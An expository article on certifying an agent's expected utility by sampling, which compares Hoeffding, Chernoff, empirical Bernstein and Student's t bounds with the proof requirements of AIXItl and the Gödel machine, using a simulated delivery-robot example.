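# Certifying expected utility by sampling: probabilistic lower bounds for agents that cannot find proofs in time

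## Why would an agent sample its expected utility instead of proving a bound on it?

An agent choosing a plan needs some idea of how well the plan will turn out on average. With unlimited time and a complete description of its situation, it could calculate that average exactly or prove a lower bound on it. Real agents usually run out of time first. A faster method is to simulate the plan many times, average the results and subtract a margin for sampling error. If the agent chooses the margin properly, the result is a lower bound on the true average, except with a small probability that the agent set beforehand. These statistical methods matter to decision theory because two well-known designs for ideal agents, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, require a proof where a real agent would have time only to sample.

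### Policies, expected utility and certificates

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule or program that fixes what the agent does in each situation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the usual setting, in which the agent outputs an action in each cycle, the environment returns a perception that includes a numerical reward, and the policy maps the whole history so far to the next action. The utility of a run is the sum of its rewards. The environment may respond randomly, so the same policy can earn different utilities on different runs. The policy's expected utility, written $V(\pi)$, is the average utility of following it over a stated probability distribution $D$ of outcomes. Hutter allows such a distribution to represent either a random environment or the agent's uncertainty about which deterministic environment it is in, and $V(\pi)$ is calculated the same way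 in both cases.

It helps to put utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) do this for rewards in *On the Computability of AIXI*, and point out that rescaling any bounded reward in an ordinary probabilistic environment doesn't change which policies are best. The scale requires known lower and upper bounds on utility.

For example, a delivery robot uses a policy $\pi$ to plan the day's route. The utility of a day is the fraction of parcels that arrive on time, so it lies in $[0,1]$. The robot has a simulator of the town with random traffic and customers. It simulates 1,000 days and finds an average utility of 0.70. It then tries to work out what this average implies about $V(\pi)$.

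The simulator is a program, so $V(\pi)$ is a perfectly definite number. Suppose each simulated day uses up 200 random bits. Then

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{2^{200}} \sum_{r \in \{0,1\}^{200}} u(\pi, r),$$

where $u(\pi, r)$ is the utility of the day that the bit string $r$ produces. The sum has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ terms. At a billion simulated days per second it would take around $5 \times 10^{43}$ years, and the robot has to leave the depot at eight. It is a resource-bounded agent: one with a fixed limit on the computation it can spend before it must act.

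Such an agent can get a certificate from its 1,000 runs. A certificate is a lower bound $L$ on $V(\pi)$, computed from samples by a rule under which $L$ exceeds $V(\pi)$ with probability at most $\delta$. The agent sets the failure probability $\delta$ in advance, at 5% or one in a million, for example, depending on the stakes.

### AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves

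AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, maximises expected reward under a mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments, in which an environment program of $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. No computer can evaluate $\xi$ exactly, so Hutter also constructs AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. The plan is to run all of these programs and act on the best suggestion.

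"Best" ought to mean the highest $\xi$-expected future reward, but that quantity is uncomputable too. Hutter's way round this is to make each program rate itself. In cycle $k$ a program $p$ outputs an action $y_k$ together with a number $w_k$, its estimate of its own future reward. A program could of course output an enormous $w_k$ and win every time. So Hutter defines a predicate, valid approximation or $\mathrm{VA}(p)$, which is true if and only if

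$$w_k \le V_k^{p\xi} \quad \text{in every cycle } k \text{ and after every possible history,}$$

where $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the $\xi$-expected reward that $p$ would go on to collect. AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$. The idea first appeared in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's technical report of 2000.

Written out, the algorithm in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has nine steps, of which the first three are a setup phase that runs once.

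1. Write down every binary string of length $l_P$ and read each as a candidate proof in a fixed formal system. Wherever a string is a correct proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ for some program $p$, keep $p$.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put each remaining program on a timer. If it has no answer after $t$ steps of a cycle, stop it and set its rating for that cycle to 0.
4. Start the first cycle.
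5. Run all the remaining programs on the actual history of actions and perceptions, each picking up its computation where it left off.
6. Find the program with the highest rating $w_k$.
7. Output that program's action.
8. Read the environment's response.
9. Move to the next cycle and go back to step 5.

Some programs can pass step 1 with a useful rating because a computation can approach the optimal $\xi$-expected reward from below. A program can run this computation for $i$ steps and use the value reached as its rating, which then provably never exceeds the program's own $\xi$-expected reward. As $i$ grows, the rating approaches the optimum. A program that cannot justify any positive rating can always use $w_k = 0$, which is valid but not useful.

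Searching for proofs takes too much computation. Step 1 checks $2^{l_P}$ strings, each taking on the order of $l_P^2$ steps, so the setup takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. Each cycle after that takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup takes roughly $10^{307}$ steps. Even that length is optimistic, because the statement $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ has to contain $p$ itself, and its proof will typically be much longer than the statement. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that the one-off setup takes far more computation than any reasonable number of cycles.

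Requiring proofs has a second drawback, which would remain even with unlimited computation. AIXItl's optimality theorem compares ratings. It guarantees that in every cycle AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose validity has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. AIXItl therefore prefers a mediocre program that can justify a high rating $w_k$ in time to an excellent one that cannot. Hutter doubts that a complex policy could act well without any internal justification for its actions, but allows that this justification may not translate into a decent estimate of the policy's expected reward. Sampling does not require a policy to justify a rating, so the delivery robot can simulate a route planner that it does not understand at all.

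### The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that it should not wait

The other design puts the burden of proof on change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose initial software has two parts, a problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. It produces pairs, each consisting of a program called *switchprog*, which could rewrite any of the machine's software including the searcher, and an attempted proof that running *switchprog* would be worthwhile. Nothing changes until the searcher proves the target theorem:

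$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

Here $u$ is expected future utility, $s(t_1)$ is the state of the machine at time $t_1$, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment at that time, and *switchbit* is a bit that triggers the rewrite when it is 1. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The formula uses $t_1$ because checking a proof takes time, and the machine has to finish before then. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps that deadline when it restates the protocol.

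The inequality is stronger than "the new software is better than the old". If *switchbit* stays at 0, the machine keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, and the right-hand side includes the value of that possibility. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for anything the searcher would otherwise have found. This is how Schmidhuber proves that every executed rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and a consistent set of axioms. A relaxed version replaces $>$ with $\ge$, so that the machine switches once it has proved that switching is no worse.

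Such proofs are sometimes short. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without computing either one. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that takes negligible time and doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. His searcher is also less crude than the one in AIXItl. It runs programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability, so it can find a long proof early if a short program generates it. But the wait for a given program is inversely proportional to its prior probability. If the language has 50 equally likely instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of about $10^{-51}$.

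Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computation, the machine must ignore improvements whose value its axioms are too weak to prove, and that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves any target theorem. A machine with limited resources also misses every improvement whose proof does not fit into its time and memory. He argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems hasty, because people adopt new drugs and seed varieties based on trials, without a proof from axioms that they are better, and are often right to do so.

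### Three obstacles to proof, and the one that sampling removes

An agent may fail to prove a true bound on $V(\pi)$ because no proof exists, because the proof is too long to find, or because the agent's axioms do not describe its environment, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

Sometimes no proof exists. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable in general. Leike and Hutter show that in the broad class of environments that AIXI considers, even finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is undecidable. These results depend on something infinite, such as an endless future or a program that may never halt. But the delivery robot's $V(\pi)$ is a finite sum, so if $V(\pi) \ge 0.65$ is true, the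 record of all $2^{200}$ runs is a proof of it, though one too long for anyone to write down.

That observation also implies a limit on what sampling can achieve. Suppose some runs might go on forever. The agent can cap the length of a run and count any run that hits the cap as utility 0. Since no utility is below 0, the expected utility of capped runs is at most $V(\pi)$, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on $V(\pi)$. The agent can therefore get a certificate without first proving that its policy halts. But the capped expected utility is again a finite sum, so any true bound on it can be proved by enumeration. When the samples come from a simulator, then, sampling lets the agent certify bounds whose proofs are hopelessly long, but not true bounds that are unprovable.

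Sampling does remove the obstacle of excessive proof length, which arises early in planning problems. When an agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether some policy's expected value exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, a result that Leike and Hutter cite from earlier work. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no one has a fast algorithm for them. That result concerns finding a good policy, and an agent that already has a candidate policy faces an easier task. It still cannot add up $10^{60}$ terms, but it can draw 1,000 of them at random. The accuracy of the average depends on how many runs it makes, not on how many it leaves out. If the simulator used 2,000 random bits per day instead of 200, the exact sum would be vastly longer, but the same 1,000 runs would be just as informative.

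Schmidhuber prefers proofs because they avoid the need to test programs by running them. In a lifelong learning problem, the value of a behaviour is the reward it earns over the agent's whole remaining life, so he argues that a naive test of one program would use up that life. This argument is sound for tests in the world, which is why sampling needs a simulator that runs much faster than the agent's life and that the agent can restart at will. The target theorem is a poor subject for sampling for the same reason, since simulating the branch in which the machine does not switch would mean simulating the rest of its life, including its proof search. Schmidhuber accepts observation when a run is short. His machine has an instruction that turns the observed contents of its own memory into a theorem, on the ground that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

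Neither proof nor sampling protects an agent from wrong assumptions about its environment. Schmidhuber answers the objection that formal proof does not suit an uncertain world by adding axioms for probability and axioms that restrict the environment to a set of possible distributions. A theorem proved from those axioms is guaranteed to hold only for that set, so if the real environment lies outside it, the theorem can be correct and the rewrite still disastrous. A simulator has the same weakness because its code plays the role of the axioms. If the robot's simulated town has no ice in January, the estimate will still leave out that ice after a million more simulated days.

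Only samples from the world itself avoid the modelling step. The robot could drive according to $\pi$ for 1,000 actual days and record the results without any axioms about traffic. But this would take nearly three years, and the robot would still have to assume that those days are independent draws from the same distribution as future days.

### What a certificate claims

A certificate is weaker than a proof, and the definition makes precise how. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the utilities of $n$ independent runs drawn from $D$. A rule for computing $L$ from these numbers has failure probability at most $\delta$ if

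$$\Pr_{X_1,\dots,X_n \sim D}\big[\,L(X_1,\dots,X_n) > V(\pi)\,\big] \le \delta,$$

whatever distribution of utilities between 0 and 1 the runs happen to have. AIXItl's predicate requires $w_k \le V_k^{p\xi}$ without exception, and for all cycles and histories at once. A certificate covers one policy from one starting situation, and tolerates a chance $\delta$ of error.

The bound $L$ applies to $V(\pi)$ under $D$, and may not hold if the distribution changes. A proved bound has the same limitation, because the "true" value in Hutter's predicate is the expected reward under $\xi$, whatever environment the agent is actually in. Proof is not completely certain either, since Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine could treat theorems only as true with some probability. The sampling agent, however, chooses its failure probability $\delta$, and a smaller $\delta$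 requires more runs.

In the inequality above, $\delta$ limits the probability that the procedure produces a false bound. $V(\pi)$ is a fixed number, while $L$ is random because it depends on which runs came up. If 10,000 robots each followed the procedure with $\delta = 0.05$, one would expect at most 500 of them to get a false bound. Once a robot has finished its runs and computed, say, $L = 0.66$, nothing random is left, and $V(\pi)$ either is at least 0.66 or is not. The robot cannot conclude that $V(\pi) \ge 0.66$ with probability 95%, because that would require a prior probability for each possible value of $V(\pi)$, and the certificate uses none.

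An absurd rule shows why the difference matters. A robot could ignore the runs, roll a twenty-sided die, and output $L = 1$ on a 20 and $L = 0$ otherwise. Its bound would be false at most one time in twenty, so the rule satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0.05$. But a robot that rolls a 20 knows its bound is false, unless its policy is perfect. The 5% limits the probability of a false bound before the roll, but gives no assurance about the bound the robot ends up with.

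That rule and the rule that always outputs 0 both meet the definition, but neither tends to put $L$ close to $V(\pi)$. A useful certificate must do that and also have a small $\delta$. It would then be weaker evidence than a proof but stronger than a benchmark gain alone, which some recent self-improving systems rely on, according to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's machine with a certificate of this general kind. The delivery robot's 1,000 utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a classical theorem on averages of bounded quantities, is enough to turn their average of 0.70 into a usable $L$.

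## How do Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds turn simulated runs into a lower bound?

Hoeffding's inequality turns the average of $n$ independent runs into the certificate

$$L = \bar X - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average utility of the runs, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest utilities that any run could have. The amount subtracted is the margin. The delivery robot has $\bar X = 0.70$, $n = 1{,}000$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so at $\delta = 0.05$ its margin is 0.039 and $L = 0.661$. The proof is short, and the tighter bounds that follow come from changing one of its steps.

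### Deriving Hoeffding's bound

We first assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and write $V$ for $V(\pi)$. The lower bound $\bar X - \varepsilon$ is false exactly when the average utility $\bar X$ of the simulated runs exceeds $V$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the proof has to show that this is unlikely.

It relies on Markov's inequality. If a random quantity $W$ is never negative, then for every $c > 0$

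$$\Pr[W \ge c] \le \frac{E[W]}{c},$$

where $E[W]$ is the expected value of $W$. If $W$ reached $c$ more often than this, those cases alone would push its average above $E[W]$.

Markov's inequality is too weak when applied directly to $\bar X$. If $V = 0.65$, it limits the probability of an average of 0.70 or more to $0.65/0.70$, or 93%, however many runs the robot makes. *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) recommends it only where a constant probability bound is enough. Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's applied to the squared error, lowers the limit to 10% for 1,000 runs, and this limit falls in proportion to $1/n$. That is still far too slow for small $\delta$, since a margin of 0.01 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ would take 2.5 billion runs.

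An exponential works much better. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, explains that the exponential function encodes all the moments of a random quantity (the averages of $X$, $X^2$, $X^3$ and so on) at once. For any $\lambda > 0$, the average exceeds $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum(X_i - V)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$, so Markov's inequality gives

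$$\Pr[\bar X - V \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\, E\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i - V)}\Big].$$

The next step uses independence. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations:

$$E\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i - V)}\Big] = \prod_{i=1}^n E\big[e^{\lambda (X_i - V)}\big].$$

Each factor now involves a single run. Hoeffding's lemma limits it to

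$$E\big[e^{\lambda (X - V)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

The lemma holds because the graph of $e^{\lambda x}$ curves upwards, so between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Hence $e^{\lambda x} \le 1 - x + x e^{\lambda}$, and taking expectations gives $E[e^{\lambda X}] \le 1 - V + V e^{\lambda}$. The right-hand side is the exact value of $E[e^{\lambda X}]$ when a run has utility 1 with probability $V$ and utility 0 otherwise, so these all-or-nothing outcomes are the worst case among distributions with the same mean.

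It remains to simplify that worst case. Let

$$H(\lambda) = \ln\big(1 - V + V e^{\lambda}\big) - \lambda V.$$

Both $H$ and its first derivative are 0 at $\lambda = 0$. The second derivative of $H$ is $q(1-q)$, which is at most $1/4$ because $q = V e^\lambda/(1 - V + V e^\lambda)$ lies between 0 and 1. Taylor's theorem then gives $H(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/8$, which proves the lemma. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives the proof in this form.

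Putting the pieces together,

$$\Pr[\bar X - V \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

This inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, and its right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For utilities between $a$ and $b$, the same argument applies to $(X-a)/(b-a)$, and converting back to the original scale multiplies the margin by $b - a$.

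The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The runs need not share a distribution, although $L$ then bounds the average of their expected utilities. But the runs must be independent, as Seldin (2025) stresses in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Suppose the robot's simulator draws the weather once for every ten days instead of every day. The 1,000 days then form 100 independent batches, and a safe calculation treats each batch average as one run. At $\delta = 0.01$, this raises the margin from 0.048 to 0.152.

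The robot must also know the range in advance. Even if all 1,000 utilities fell between 0.4 and 0.9, it could not use $b - a = 0.5$, because the next run might fall outside that range. If the utility has no known limits, this formula gives no certificate. The robot must fix $\pi$ and $n$ before it sees any of the runs.

### Confidence is cheap and precision is expensive

Suppose the robot is testing a candidate to replace its current route planner, and 1,000 simulated days with the candidate average 0.72. The certificate is $L = 0.672$ at $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 0.637$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Reducing the allowed probability of a false bound by a factor of ten thousand lowers $L$ by only 0.035, because the margin subtracted from the average grows with the square root of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

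Precision is another matter. To find how many runs a given margin $\varepsilon$ requires, solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{(b-a)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. For utilities between 0 and 1 the numbers are roughly as follows.

| Margin $\varepsilon$ | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 920 | 2,800 |
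| 0.01 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 2.3 million | 6.9 million |

An agent that has time for 69,000 runs can therefore get a margin of 0.01 with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The same number of runs is too few for a margin of 0.001, even at a 5% risk. It therefore makes sense for such an agent to choose a very small $\delta$ and accept a larger $\varepsilon$.

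A sharper inequality can improve the factor in front of the square root, but it cannot remove the square root in general, because the random error of an average of $n$ runs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that Hoeffding's 1963 results were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted some missing factors.

Those refinements still use limited information about the runs. Hoeffding's margin must be wide enough for the worst distribution on the interval, and many policies produce distributions far from that worst case. If the robot's daily utility has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 1,000 days has a standard error of about 0.003, and the margin of 0.048 is fifteen times that. The true probability of a false bound is then far below the stated 1%. The robot could have claimed a much tighter lower bound if it had used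 the variation observed in the runs.

### Success-or-failure outcomes and the Chernoff bound

Sometimes a run has only two outcomes, as when a robot either returns to the depot before its battery is empty or does not. $V(\pi)$ is then the probability that it returns. The field of statistical model checking, described by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, is built on this case. It simulates finite runs of a probabilistic system and bounds the probability that the system has some property, at a failure probability that the user chooses.

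Ashok and colleagues call the technique very efficient when the runs have limited length and no choices remain open. The problem gets much harder when runs can go on forever and the method must also find the best policy. They cite an earlier algorithm that, on a system with only 12 states, would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. The robot's problem is of the easier kind because its policy is fixed and each run lasts one day.

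The Chernoff bound suits such outcomes. It follows from the derivation above if one leaves out the Taylor step and instead finds the $\lambda$ that minimises the bound based on $1 - V + Ve^\lambda$ exactly. The answer involves the relative entropy between two success rates $q$ and $p$, a measure of how different they are:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For any $q > V$, the bound, which Mulzer proves in five ways, is

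$$\Pr[\bar X \ge q] \le e^{-n D(q\|V)}.$$

The technique is named after Chernoff, whose *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952) studies tests that reject a hypothesis when a sum of independent observations is too low. Mulzer notes that people often credit the exponential trick itself to Bernstein.

To get a certificate, let $L$ be the smallest $p \le \bar X$ for which $D(\bar X\,\|\,p) \le \ln(1/\delta)/n$. There is no simple formula for $L$, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. With 720 successes in 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives $L = 0.676$, compared with Hoeffding's 0.672. The bound is never worse than Hoeffding's, because $D(q\,\|\,p) \ge 2(q-p)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. The bound also holds for utilities between 0 and 1, since the straight-line step of the proof reduces them to the all-or-nothing case.

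An improvement of 0.004 is hardly worth the trouble. But the gain is large when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the robot's battery lasts in all 1,000 runs. Then $D$ simplifies to $\ln(1/p)$, and the condition on $L$ becomes $L^{n} = \delta$. In terms of the failure rate, the upper limit is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is about 0.0046 at $\delta = 0.01$. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.048 from the same runs, a limit ten times higher, and would need about 109,000 clean runs to reach 0.0046. In this case the Chernoff limit is also exact. A policy with failure rate $f$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$, so no valid method could claim less than 0.0046 after a clean record and still keep to 1%.

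The Chernoff limit is slightly loose when there are a few failures. After 5 failures in 1,000 runs, its upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0151, compared with about 0.013 from an exact binomial calculation and 0.053 from Hoeffding's bound. An agent with two-valued outcomes may as well do the exact calculation, which takes very little computation compared with the simulation.

### Using the variance that the runs reveal

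Most utilities are not all-or-nothing. On a typical day the robot may deliver between 60% and 80% of its parcels on time, and neither Hoeffding's nor Chernoff's bound benefits from that regularity. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from a known result that does, Bennett's inequality. It gives the lower bound

$$\bar X - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n},$$

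where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the utility of one run. For large $n$ the last term hardly matters, and the margin is about $2\sigma$ times Hoeffding's. Since $\sigma$ cannot exceed $1/2$ for utilities between 0 and 1, that factor is never above 1, and it can be far below.

An agent that does not know $V(\pi)$ will not know $\sigma$ either. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a second inequality. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the sample, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

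$$\sigma \le s + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

They use each inequality with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $\delta$. Substituting the second into the first gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

$$L = \bar X - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

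The odd-looking 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bennett's inequality plus 2 for the uncertainty about $\sigma$.

For 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is roughly $0.103\,s + 0.012$, which is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.048 when $s$ is below about 0.35. If the candidate planner's daily utility has a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin is 0.023 and $L = 0.697$. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 4,500 runs to give the same margin. If each run instead scores 0 or 1 and the mean is still 0.72, $s$ is about 0.45 and $L$ drops to 0.661, below Hoeffding's 0.672.

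The last term makes the bound a poor choice for small samples. With 100 runs, it is tighter than Hoeffding's only if $s$ is below about 0.08, and with 50 runs it is looser even if every run has the same utility. Its advantage grows with $n$, because its margin shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$, instead of $1/\sqrt n$, when the policy's utility barely varies.

The robot can choose one bound before sampling, or compute two bounds at $\delta/2$ each and keep the higher one. Halving $\delta$ lowers each bound only slightly, for the reason already given. The robot should not compute several bounds at $\delta = 0.01$ each and keep the highest, because they could fail on different samples, and the highest may then be false more than 1% of the time.

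### Comparing two policies on the same random inputs

To decide whether to replace an incumbent that averaged 0.70 in its own 1,000 runs, the robot needs a lower bound on the difference $V(\pi') - V(\pi)$, where $\pi'$ is the candidate and $\pi$ is the incumbent. A certificate of 0.672 for the candidate alone is not enough.

The obvious approach is to simulate each policy on its own random days. But some days are bad for any planner, and if the incumbent happens to draw more of them, the candidate looks better than it is. Paired runs avoid this. The robot draws a random string $r$, simulates both policies on it, and records

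$$Z = u(\pi', r) - u(\pi, r).$$

The expected value of $Z$ is exactly $V(\pi') - V(\pi)$. The two utilities in a pair depend on each other, but this does no harm, since the bounds require only that different pairs be independent. The variance of $Z$ is

$$\sigma_{\pi'}^2 + \sigma_{\pi}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\pi'}\sigma_{\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two utilities. If both have a standard deviation of 0.10 and $\rho = 0.9$, then $Z$ has a standard deviation of about 0.045. With separate days it would be 0.141.

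Pairing makes Hoeffding's bound worse. $Z$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $b - a = 2$, and a margin of 0.02 at $\delta = 0.01$ takes 23,000 pairs. Running the policies on separate days and applying the inequality to all the runs together takes only 11,500 runs of each policy for the same margin, because there are then twice as many independent quantities, each with half the range. Hoeffding's margin depends only on ranges, so the correlation between paired runs doesn't reduce it.

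The empirical Bernstein bound does benefit from pairing. It needs about 1,500 pairs for a margin of 0.02, compared with about 2,400 runs of each policy on separate days. (Its last term doubles for a range of 2.) With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be 0.029, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.02, so the robot could not yet certify that the candidate is better.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use paired runs on a language agent that answers questions by searching and reading documents. They restore the state of the agent's tools twice at a saved decision point. In one branch the agent takes the action it originally chose, and in the other it takes an alternative. The same fixed policy then finishes both. The branches share random draws where possible, without changing either branch's distribution. The average difference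 in final score estimates how much the decision was worth. They use this estimate as a training signal but don't put a certified bound on it.

Each run scores 0 or 1, so the difference within each pair is $-1$, 0 or 1. An agent can use the Chernoff bound, with $\delta/2$ for each rate, to bound the rate of wins from below and the rate of losses from above, then subtract the second bound from the first. Seldin's textbook covers this idea as the split-kl inequality. It works well when most pairs are ties, as they will be if the candidate differs from the incumbent only in rare situations.

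If the simulator draws all its random bits from one stream, an extra random choice by the candidate in the morning may shift every later bit by one place, and the two policies will no longer face the same afternoon traffic. The comparison is still valid, since each policy still faces the right distribution, but most of the gain from pairing is lost. Using separate streams for traffic, customers and the policy's own choices prevents this. Meng and colleagues restore hidden details such as internal tool counters for the same reason.

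### Certified bounds and Student's t

In practice many people who want a lower bound on a mean use none of these inequalities. They use Student's t:

$$L_t = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of the t distribution, about 2.33 for $\delta = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The formula needs no known range. It is exact if the utilities are normally distributed, and for other distributions it relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent runs become approximately normal.

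*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for fine-tuning language models to be helpful while keeping the expected harm of their responses, as scored by a separate cost model, below a limit. The method trains a candidate on one part of the data, then uses held-out prompts to compute an upper bound on its expected cost. Reversing the sign turns this into a lower bound on expected utility. The method returns the candidate if the upper bound on cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The main version computes the bound using Student's t, and an appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead.

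The attraction of Student's t is easy to see from the robot's numbers. The table gives $L$ for 1,000 runs at $\delta = 0.01$.

| Runs | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Empirical Bernstein | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 successes, 280 failures | 0.672 | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.687 |
| Mean 0.72, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.672 | 0.676 | 0.697 | 0.713 |
| 1,000 successes, no failures | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

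Student's t gives the highest bound in the first two rows, and it is probably accurate for data like these. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 42,000 runs to match the margin from Student's t in the second row.

The bound fails in the last row. A sample without failures has a standard deviation of zero, so the margin is zero and the robot concludes that its policy never fails. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, the robot will see 1,000 clean runs, and therefore compute a false bound, with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. The nominal probability of a false bound, $\delta$, was 1%. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million would not help, since the margin would still be zero.

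The overshoot of 0.001 may not matter for parcels, but it matters to an agent that will accept a policy only if its success rate is above 0.9995. An agent that uses Student's t loses the guarantee that $\delta$ holds for any distribution the runs might have. The normal approximation becomes good with enough runs, by the central limit theorem, but how many it takes depends on the distribution, which the agent does not know. A very small $\delta$ makes this worse because the bound then depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where the approximation is usually least accurate.

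Chittepu and colleagues state that their theorem assumes normality, and they argue that this is a reasonable approximation for large samples. In 30 experimental trials with $\delta = 0.1$, their method never returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost model. If the trials were independent, the formula for clean records puts the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the 10% allowed. This is weak support for the t bound, because every candidate passed the safety test. If all of them were comfortably safe, even a bound with far too small a margin would have made no mistakes.

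Switching to Hoeffding's inequality would restore the guarantee, but it requires known limits on the costs, which a learned cost model does not necessarily have. Suppose the model's designers built it so that every cost lies between $-20$ and $20$, and the costs had a standard deviation of 5. With the 4,000 test prompts that Chittepu and colleagues set aside and $\delta = 0.1$, Student's t would give a margin of 0.10 and Hoeffding's inequality one of 0.68. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.10 would take about 45 times as many prompts.

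## When does a valid bound say nothing about the utility that matters?

Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of possible utilities, which for the delivery robot has so far been 1. Suppose the robot can also hit a pedestrian, and its designers give a day when this happens a utility of −1,000,000. For 1,000 runs at $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is about 48,000, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about $2 \times 10^{14}$ runs. A lower bound of −48,000 is valid, but it doesn't help the robot choose a route planner.

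Even a tight bound can be unhelpful if it bounds the wrong quantity. The simulator may differ from the town, or the town may change once the robot adopts the policy. In some problems, there is nothing random to sample.

### Disasters too rare to show up in the runs

Suppose a planner averages a utility of 0.70 on ordinary days but hits someone once in 10,000 days, and these accidents lower its expected utility by 100, to about −99. The probability that 1,000 simulated days contain no accident is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In that case the runs look the same as those of a planner that never hits anyone, so any formula applied to them gives the same result for both planners.

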